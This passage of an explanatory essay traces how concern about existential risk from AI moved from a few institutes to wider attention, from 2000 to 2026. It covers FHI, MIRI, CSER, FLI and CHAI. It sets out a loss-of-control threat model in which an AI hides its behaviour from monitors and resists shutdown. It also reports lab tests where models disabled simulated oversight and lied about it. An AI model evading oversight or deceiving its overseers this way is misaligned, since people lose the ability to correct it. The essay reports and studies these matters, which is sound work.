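# Public and academic attitudes toward existential risk from AI: how a specialist concern was kept at the margins and what has changed

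## What existential risk means and how an institution takes up a concern

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since about 2000 a small number of philosophers, computer scientists and donors have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, as do nuclear war and engineered pathogens. For most of that time the argument circulated in a few institutes, at invitation-only meetings and on specialist internet forums, while most university departments, public funders and legislatures did not take it up. By September 2026 it had reached the general news, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* was explaining the scenarios to ordinary readers. Polls now find that majorities are worried, but universities and governments have changed their approach much less.

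### Existential, catastrophic and present harms

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover from them (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

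Under this definition, a disaster that people survive is still existential if they permanently lose the chance to rebuild or develop. Enormous suffering does not qualify by itself. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. He also counted a danger as a risk whenever people at the time could not rule it out. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk. Under this generous standard, a danger can count as a risk before anyone has settled how likely it is or how much attention it deserves.

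Many people use the term more narrowly. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), observed that writers more often mean the death of the whole species. The US Congress chose this narrow sense in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, which excludes permanent ruin short of extinction. People also differ in what they mean by p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios noted that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people can therefore give the same number for different outcomes.

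Catastrophic risk is a looser category with a much lower threshold. Congress defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, where an advanced AI model materially contributes. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. A politician who supports rules against "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore have no view on extinction.

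Present harms are those already happening, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and fraud, and researchers can count at least some of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to chart harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Evidence about more extreme risks comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The two categories overlap, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from over 100 experts, concentrates on "emerging risks" and leaves out topics such as bias and copyright that its 2025 edition covered. Yet its emerging risks include scams and cyberattacks that already have victims.

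### Two routes from AI to catastrophe

One route runs through loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build a system that can plan over long periods, act on its own and conceal what it is doing from the people who monitor it.
2. Training leaves the system with a goal that differs from the one its developers had in mind.
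3. People connect the system to things that matter, such as power grids, financial systems or cloud computing, partly because their competitors are doing so.
4. The system works around attempts to correct it or shut it down, because a shutdown would prevent it from reaching the goal.
5. Nobody can regain control, and the goal leaves little or no room for human beings.

Newcomers tend to find the mismatch of goals the strangest part, but it also has the simplest demonstrations. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people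 intend. In 2002, Bostrom described an extreme case in which people ask a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The main objection is that all this is untestable speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support, many based on unproven ideas about machine consciousness. They concluded that the futures these papers describe "can neither be proven or disproven", only judged more or less plausible, and they want attention to shift to how companies and governments are building AI into society now.

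This seems a fair complaint about much of that literature, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the route, since a claim that nobody can disprove may still be true. Some of the steps can also be tested, even if the whole chain cannot. Evidence about the early steps is growing, though the last one remains conjecture. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. But Bengio's team judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Axios repeated that judgement in September 2026, while pointing to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

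Some sceptics accept that each step could happen but argue that people will have several chances to intervene before a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines this and two other common counterarguments and finds none a compelling reason to discount the risk. The argument is reassuring only to the extent that people would recognise when to intervene, which is hard with a system that can hide its behaviour.

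The other route needs no disobedient machine. People use AI to cause mass harm:

1. A government, a group or one person wants to kill on a huge scale and lacks the expertise.
2. An AI system supplies much of what is missing.
3. The attackers obtain what they need and carry out the practical work.
4. The attack, perhaps with an engineered pathogen or against essential infrastructure, outruns the defences.
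5. Humanity dies out, or loses so much that it never recovers.

Here the AI may do exactly what its user wants. If solving alignment meant only making AI obey its user, it would not block this route and might make it easier. The routes can also combine, because a system outside human control might use the same weapons.

Experts still disagree about how much AI helps a would-be attacker. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But some experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work remain serious obstacles. A later expert statement, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, warned that advances in AI are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

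The main objection concerns the last step, from catastrophe to extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no describable scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he explained that humans would be hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. His team found that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about, and judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

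Vermeer's team studied AI as the attacker, but its point about numbers and dispersal applies equally to human attackers. The point is strongest against the narrow definition in US law. The team deliberately set aside societal collapse, which counts under Bostrom's definition if it is permanent. The disagreement is then about whether a few hundred thousand survivors could rebuild, and nobody has good evidence on that.

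### What it means to say that people are worried

The claim that the public is worried about extinction from AI can mean at least four things. Suppose a hospital receptionist agrees to take part in a telephone poll.

An interviewer asks a woman an open question about the most important problems facing the country. She mentions rents, waiting lists and the cost of food, but not AI. The interviewer then asks whether she has heard the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. She has heard it from her son and on the radio, and she supposes it is possible. Finally, the interviewer reads out ten issues and asks her to rank them in the order the government should deal with them, and she puts AI eighth.

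Her answers show awareness, because she has heard of the idea, and agreement, because she accepts that it could happen. They also show low salience, meaning the issue doesn't readily come to mind unprompted, and low priority, meaning she ranks it low when it competes with other issues for money or attention. One newspaper could truthfully report that she believes AI may end humanity, and another that AI is not among her concerns.

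Other combinations of the four are also possible. A scholar who spends her career arguing that the extinction scenario is nonsense is well aware of the concern and finds it highly salient, but does not agree with it. A voter might rarely think about AI and still rank it near the top when he sees it on a list.

Organisations, like the receptionist, can agree with a concern without giving it priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, accepted that people must eventually face the existential risk from highly capable AI, but argued that policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time to more urgent harms. That ranking rested partly on a judgement that general intelligence in machines "seems remote", which was contestable in July 2025 and is harder to defend now. A stronger version of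 this position is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found no empirical support for that claim. But even someone who doubts that the two concerns compete for attention still has to decide how to divide a fixed budget between them.

### The signs that an institution has taken up a concern

Institutions don't have beliefs in the way that a receptionist does, so the better evidence is what they spend money on and what they oblige people to do. Six signs are fairly easy to check:

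- Posts. A university or agency employs people, preferably on permanent contracts, whose job descriptions include the subject. A two-year fellowship that a private donor pays for is weaker evidence.
- Courses that count towards a degree, as opposed to a reading group that students run for themselves.
- Journal space. In 2024 *Science* carried *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), whose list of dangers includes an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hostile papers count as well, since a discipline that publishes rebuttals has at least begun to argue about the matter.
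- Public grants, where a state funder pays for the research after its usual review. Philanthropic money shows what philanthropists think.
- Laws that name the risk and require somebody to do something about it.
- Agencies with staff and a continuing duty to study or reduce the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested how well models perform tasks relevant to copying themselves, is one example.

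The list excludes speeches, even notable ones, because a speech does not commit anyone to a budget. Bareis and colleagues recount one from September 2023, in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament.

Even the firmer signs of uptake fall short of the full concern that Bostrom described. The American act of 2022 orders the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. Pielke reported in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has since published the first assessment. But the act's definitions refer to "emerging technologies" and never mention AI, and a report every ten years is a slow response to a technology that changes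 every few months. California's law is directly about AI, but its threshold is so low that legislators could pass it without considering extinction.

Journal space is similarly ambiguous. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed the 81 papers that remained after screening. That is a small number for a subject more than twenty years old, although their search terms and their restriction to original articles must have excluded some work.

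Institutional uptake lagged far behind the argument for two decades. Bostrom was already puzzled in 2002 by how little systematic work existed, and he offered three partial explanations: the gravest risks came from future technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was speculative and belonged to no single discipline, and thinking about it was depressing. The first has lost much of its force now that hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. Critics still complain that the subject is speculative, as the review by Bareis and colleagues shows.

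A newer question is why institutional uptake still trails public worry in late 2026. Disbelief might explain much of the original lag, but it can't explain nearly as much of the present gap, since so many people tell pollsters they are worried. The obvious possible explanations are low salience, low priority and the ordinary slowness of universities and parliaments.

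## 2000 to 2014: The concern forms outside university departments

In July 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. ("The singularity" is a name for the point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows.) The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, became the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence. By its own account, Yudkowsky came to think between 2000 and 2003 that alignment would be a serious problem, and most of the institute's research turned to it.

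He found many of his early readers among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an early text that he posted to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list. Bostrom had joined the same community in the 1990s, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. So some of the first people to worry about superintelligence had been looking forward to it. This background makes it hard to dismiss them as enemies of technology, but it also gave outsiders an easy reason to treat the subject as science fiction.

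Bostrom put the concern into academic papers. His 2002 paper had supplied the definition of existential risk, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits a 2003 paper of his with popularising the "paperclip maximiser". This thought experiment makes the same point as his story of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, except that the machine's goal is to make paperclips rather than do mathematics. In another 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that the future could hold so much happiness that even delaying it would be an enormous loss, and that extinction would mean losing all of it.

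Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the most cautious version of the calculation, which leaves out space travel and digital minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives on average.

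The argument depends mainly on the assumption, which Bostrom stated openly, that people who may never exist count as much as people alive now. Someone who rejects it can still worry about the present population, but loses the reason for putting a tiny reduction in extinction risk ahead of almost everything else. Nobody can measure a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point, and Bostrom conceded that theories of this kind have unsolved problems with extremely small probabilities. Still, the calculation gives people a reason to spend their careers on something that probably won't happen, which few other arguments do.

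In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. It was a specialist centre, meaning an institute set up mainly to study existential or catastrophic risk or the control of advanced AI. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million that year, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. Anders Sandberg, an early recruit, wrote in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders like research to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI started with none of these.

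FHI, which closed in 2024, was based at a university, but in its early years this was little evidence that the university had taken up the concern. Its staff had temporary contracts and no teaching duties. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the three salaried researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills. AI was one subject among several at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and it became a main research topic only around 2011. Between the conference and then, much of the argument took place online. FHI had helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there grew into the forum LessWrong.

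### The AAAI panel of 2009

AI researchers did look at the question in these years. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members named by AAAI were among the most eminent people in the field, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng. Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or FHI, although the panel's brief included responding to fears about loss of human control.

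The members worked by email and telephone for several months, in groups on long-term outcomes, nearer-term problems, and law and ethics. Nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The biologists had met soon after learning how to modify genes, during a moratorium on the research. The chairs wanted to share the biologists' sense of responsibility but not their urgency. They observed that AI researchers were openly a little disappointed by how slowly their field was moving.

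Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (computers designing ever more intelligent computers), a coming singularity, and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could show how likely one was. The group on nearer-term problems discussed a modest early version of the misuse route, in which criminals and hostile governments use AI to write better malware.

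The chairs gave almost no argument for the scepticism. They mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" that the field ought to share with the public, but they did not explain it. The closest thing in their report is the remark about slow progress, which was a decent reason in 2009 to think the danger distant but was much less reassuring about what would happen if progress sped up.

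Little else from the panel became public. Six members presented highlights that July in a one-hour session at a large AI conference (IJCAI, 2009). The chairs called their report interim and said a final one was still to come. When Springer reprinted it in a 2012 book about the singularity, its title was still *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and AAAI's page on the panel links only to that report, the conference slides and one newspaper article. A final report may exist, but it doesn't seem to have been made public. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that much longer project back to the panel.

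The press coverage was a poor guide to what the experts thought. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", although the panel had concluded nearly the opposite.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

In August 2012, Bostrom tried to measure academic neglect of human extinction by searching Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He published the results as a bar chart in his 2013 paper. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in a book critical of his approach, reports the figures as 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

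The comparison is memorable, but the ratio depends heavily on the search. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a forum post from 2019, tried again on Google Scholar, counting results since 2018:

| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
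| The three phrases above, plus terms for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

Search results for beetles outnumber those for existential risk by about four to one in the narrowest search and by less than two to one in the widest. Excluding results that were only citations cut the beetle total to 1,080, below the total for existential risk, but a sample showed that many of the risk results were unrelated to the topic.

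A count like this is fair evidence that few academics were writing about human extinction under that name, and that a young researcher could more easily get paid and published for work on beetles. It is a poor measure of total effort, because governments spend money on preventing nuclear war and pandemics without using the phrase, and Bostrom accepted in a note that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual risks. The search would also have found little trace of the Asilomar panel, whose twenty-five leading researchers considered loss of control for months but left only one short interim report.

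Counting papers also can't show how many there should be. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called Bostrom's complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", because somebody will make a life's work of any topic. That misses his point, which was about proportion. But the count may be low partly because few people knew how to study the subject. As the forum post observed, a student who wants to study dung beetles can follow a professor into a national park with some traps, while research on human extinction had few courses and few reliable methods. That is a reason to work out better methods before expecting many more papers.

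### Cambridge and MIT lend their names

The next two organisations had better-known founders. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER (2021), Price and Tallinn had talked about catastrophic risk in a taxi in Copenhagen and then approached Rees, who had published a book on the subject, *Our Final Century*, almost a decade earlier. The three set out, in the words of CSER's history, "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's reputation, towards the problem.

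Cambridge announced the centre that November, when it had a reputation but no premises or long-term funding. In the announcement, the founders noted that the university had just turned 800 and said they hoped to reduce the risk that nobody would be around for its thousandth birthday. The South China Morning Post covered the centre's first public lecture, saying that the scenarios might sound like Hollywood plots and then giving the founders' case that they deserved serious study. This was kinder than Popular Science's treatment of Bostrom, and having the Astronomer Royal on the platform probably helped.

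The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its founding to May 2014 in *Our history*. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders: Tallinn again, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) describes the launch as an evening event in an MIT lecture hall, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. Two of the five speakers covered genetics and synthetic biology, one covered the economy, one covered near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and only Tallinn covered long-term AI.

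Tallinn was in both founding groups and occasionally visited FHI, which suggests how small this world was. Rees, Price, Tegmark and Aguirre had secure academic reputations, but in physics, astronomy and philosophy. AI researchers were mostly right if they thought the warnings came from people outside their field.

### *Superintelligence* and the first reply from AI researchers

That complaint became harder to make in 2014. In April Tegmark, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article for general readers, arguing that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. Hawking drew the attention, but Russell mattered more to AI researchers because he had co-written the field's main textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He had started raising the issue at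 an AI conference in 2013 and later founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed a few months later. He had begun a general book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI kept growing until it took over. FHI had circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new AI company, was a speaker. In the book, Bostrom argued for the loss-of-control route in much more detail than in the paperclip story, so critics could now dispute individual steps of the argument. One step was that a system might behave well while it was weak and misbehave once nobody could stop it, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

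*Superintelligence* sold well. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Musk later gave FHI money, which Ough describes as the first major funding for AI safety work. In October 2014 Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". None of this persuaded university departments, but the concern now had much larger donors and an audience among people who wanted to build advanced AI. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI the following year, so the warning about advanced AI was tied to an ambition to build it, as it had been at Yudkowsky's institute.

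Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Some dismissed the book as philosophy. Its author was trained in philosophy, but this dismissal did not answer his argument. Some also dismissed Russell as a representative of an older style of AI. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012 after years out of favour, and their leading advocates, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, all played down the danger at first. By about 2016, Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had come to think the concern was valid and worth the time of a few people, but less pressing than other problems.

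The best-known reply came from Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel. He said that worrying about superintelligent machines was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This was an argument about timing, since the problem might still become real one day. It holds if people will have plenty of warning and can solve the problem quickly once they see it coming, but if the solution needs decades of research, the work has to start while the danger still looks remote. Neither side had good evidence on how long the research would take. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller did, however, ask experts when they expected machines to match human abilities.

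Other AI researchers were beginning to take the concern more seriously. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after Asilomar, Ng's co-panellist Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that the warnings from outside AI had seemed too alarmist. Since then he had noticed a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. This suggests that laboratory results did more than *Superintelligence* to change minds. However, "a good fraction" is only his impression, and he may have been speaking to a sympathetic audience, since FLI hosts the slides. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, saw less change, telling Transformer that most academics went on regarding alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

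## 2015 to 2022: Invitation-only meetings and the specialist centres

Over the first weekend of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading. FLI told the public about the conference only after it ended, which *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post from the time, called unusual. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, helped organise the conference. This time Yudkowsky and Bostrom were on the programme too. The other guests included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, the president of AAAI, Elon Musk and Google's general counsel.

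The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, to allow "candid and constructive discussions" (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). FLI called this the Chatham House rule, but its wording was a little stricter than the usual rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it.

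Three of the four main sessions covered the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and law and ethics, so most of the programme was not about extinction. The fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk and a panel that included Yudkowsky. After lunch people split into small groups and talked on the beach.

FLI later published the timetable and, in *The Future of AI* (2015), short biographies of the participants. It also posted slides from 13 of the 17 speakers. Hassabis and Musk are among the four whose slides weren't posted, though they may not have used any. The slides in which Selman noted a change of sentiment among AI researchers probably come from this meeting. Outsiders can't find out what was said in the discussion, such as whether Selman and Yudkowsky argued, or how worried the people from DeepMind sounded.

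The main public result of the conference was an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". FLI released it shortly afterwards with a list of research priorities, the Future of Humanity Institute reported. The signatories wrote about avoiding pitfalls and did not mention extinction. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote openly that the letter followed a "recent private conference". Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The money was philanthropic, but some of it went to university researchers who had never had a grant for this kind of work.

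### Asilomar and the 23 principles

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. This time the organisers wanted a joint statement. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes breakout groups looking for basic principles that everyone could accept. They produced 23, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) called a major outcome of the meeting. Under one principle, people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Under another, teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

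The existential risk principle went further than the open letter, and it was signed by people who worked on AI for a living. But none of the principles were binding. In the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), FLI describes them as "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance, though FLI organised the event and is not an independent judge of it. A California resolution introduced in 2023 (available on LegiScan) reproduced the principles, but a resolution of that kind doesn't commit a legislature to spending money or changing the law.

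Asilomar was also invitation-only, but much of it was online within weeks. FLI posted videos of the talks. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) summarised the technical workshop in slides that name the researchers and their approaches to teaching human values to machines. An interested student in 2017 could have learned most of what the speakers had prepared.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

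Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Its main funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The funder hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

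CHAI was much more like an ordinary university research group than FHI had been in its early years. It was based in Berkeley's AI laboratory and trained doctoral students. By 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2020).

CHAI aimed to change how AI researchers set up their problems. In what Russell calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume it is complete and correct. If the objective is slightly wrong, a capable machine will pursue it anyway. Under CHAI's alternative, the machine's purpose is to help people get the future they prefer, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats their behaviour as evidence.

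"The off-switch game", which CHAI researchers published in 2017, shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot is considering an action it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner.

- If it goes ahead, the average result is +2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it proposes the action and leaves the off switch to the owner, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −6. The average result is +5.

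So the robot does best by letting its owner decide, because she knows something it doesn't. This depends on her judging correctly, and the benefit disappears once the robot is certain what she wants. Russell acknowledged that a robot which is certain and mistaken could still resist being switched off, and claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

Russell wanted CHAI's approach to become normal in mainstream AI research rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so the centre sent most of its papers to the most selective AI and machine learning conferences. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. He also addressed the general public through his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and the BBC's Reith Lectures, which he gave in 2021. CHAI put the lectures' audience in the tens of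 millions.

CHAI, at Berkeley, also made some progress in establishing the subject at universities. It ran three graduate courses between 2016 and 2020. One of its students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, became an assistant professor at MIT after giving a job talk about misalignment. CHAI believed this was the first such appointment at a major university. Public money came more slowly, and CHAI relied mainly on private gifts. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, dated its first government-funded workshop to October 2022, when the US National Science Foundation supported a meeting of 51 people.

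### The annual workshop

The centre's main private event was its annual workshop, first held on 5 and 6 May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. About 30 people attended that year, rising to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when the workshop was held online. CHAI (2022) reported nearly 145 attendees at Asilomar in June 2022, with panels and keynotes during the day, and beach walks and bonfires "to bring the AI safety community together".

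Russell described the guest list as "highly curated from recommendations by past participants", with some newcomers each year. For the 2020 meeting, the organisers invited 24 people from China, partly because CHAI hoped to help prevent an arms race.

CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023) records a fairly relaxed rule on sharing. The organisers told guests that the attendee list was "not secret" and that they could say whom they had met. Under the Chatham House rule in its usual form, guests could also use what they learned but needed explicit permission to attribute it to anyone.

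Some attendees wrote about what they heard. Alex Flint went to one workshop and the following week published a summary, *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, on the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical discussion. People who had not been invited could therefore read what Russell was proposing. Flint wrote that the talks had given him his clearest picture yet of the agenda.

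Eldred, a less technical visitor, left a more candid record in *An AI Safety Conference Is a Strange Meal*. It describes a weekend conference where Russell gave the keynote, though it doesn't say who organised it. Eldred clapped when Russell explained how machines might learn human values by watching people. Then the idea unsettled him, because it seemed to mean handing philosophy over to computers. He enjoyed the weekend but thought that "hardcore AI people can seem cult-like".

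The part of the meetings that stayed private was mainly conversation. Readers can find CHAI's theories, its papers and several of its own criticisms of them, but not which guests objected or how likely each guest thought a catastrophe was. This makes it harder to study how opinion changed, because a researcher's private estimate of the danger may differ a lot from what they put in a paper.

### Did the reasons for privacy hold up?

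People usually defend closed meetings on AI risk on four grounds: encouraging candour, protecting reputations, avoiding hype and avoiding speeding up a race. Candour is the one FLI gave in writing. The other three fit the circumstances, but statements of them from organisers are harder to find.

The argument that privacy allowed candour is difficult to test, since nobody knows what the guests would have said with a journalist present. It seems most plausible for people like Google's general counsel, whose remarks a newspaper could have reported as company policy, and weaker for researchers presenting technical work. The Future of Humanity Institute described a series of 17 talks and four weekend workshops from these years, which Russell opened. The organisers posted the slides and began putting the videos online. The Puerto Rico meeting in 2015 was as private as the AAAI panel in 2009, but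 its organisers planned to publish more. The panel left only its interim report, while the meeting led to a letter, a research agenda and a grant programme.

An AI researcher in 2015 had a reputation to protect, because most of the field still considered existential risk a fringe subject. But FLI published a group photograph with names, so the rule kept people's opinions private but not their attendance. CHAI came to see openness as the better way to make the subject respectable. One of its stated goals was "legitimacy building", which meant being frank about its concern with existential risk so that other researchers could more easily publish papers and write proposals about it.

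Russell's experience suggests that speaking frankly about AI risk did not have to ruin a career, at least for the co-author of the field's main textbook. He received an OBE in 2021 and a major research award from the International Joint Conference on AI in 2022. Several CHAI students also found good academic posts. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because CHAI's list of successful graduates would not include a young researcher who kept quiet or left the field.

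The misleading headline about the 2009 panel is a reason to doubt that closed meetings limit hype, because readers had little published material to check it against. Russell later tried the opposite approach, writing *Human Compatible* partly to inform the public in what CHAI called a "non-sensationalist way". He was less restrained in 2017, when he helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people. CHAI cited an estimate from Tallinn that the film had more than 75 million views.

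The argument about a race is the most serious of the four, and it was discussed at the meetings. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) recorded that Bostrom spoke at Asilomar about openness, on which he had recently published. He worried that sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competing developers, so that one who slowed down to be careful would lose. But he thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals was probably beneficial. His argument therefore supports keeping some technical discoveries private but gives little support to closed discussion of safety.

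Future competitors attended these meetings, which were closed to the press. DeepMind's founders were at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, as were Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found the rival company OpenAI before the end of that year. The conference cannot fairly be blamed for the race between them, since they already wanted to build advanced AI and had other ways of meeting, but its privacy did not obviously slow them down either.

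### The same people in the room

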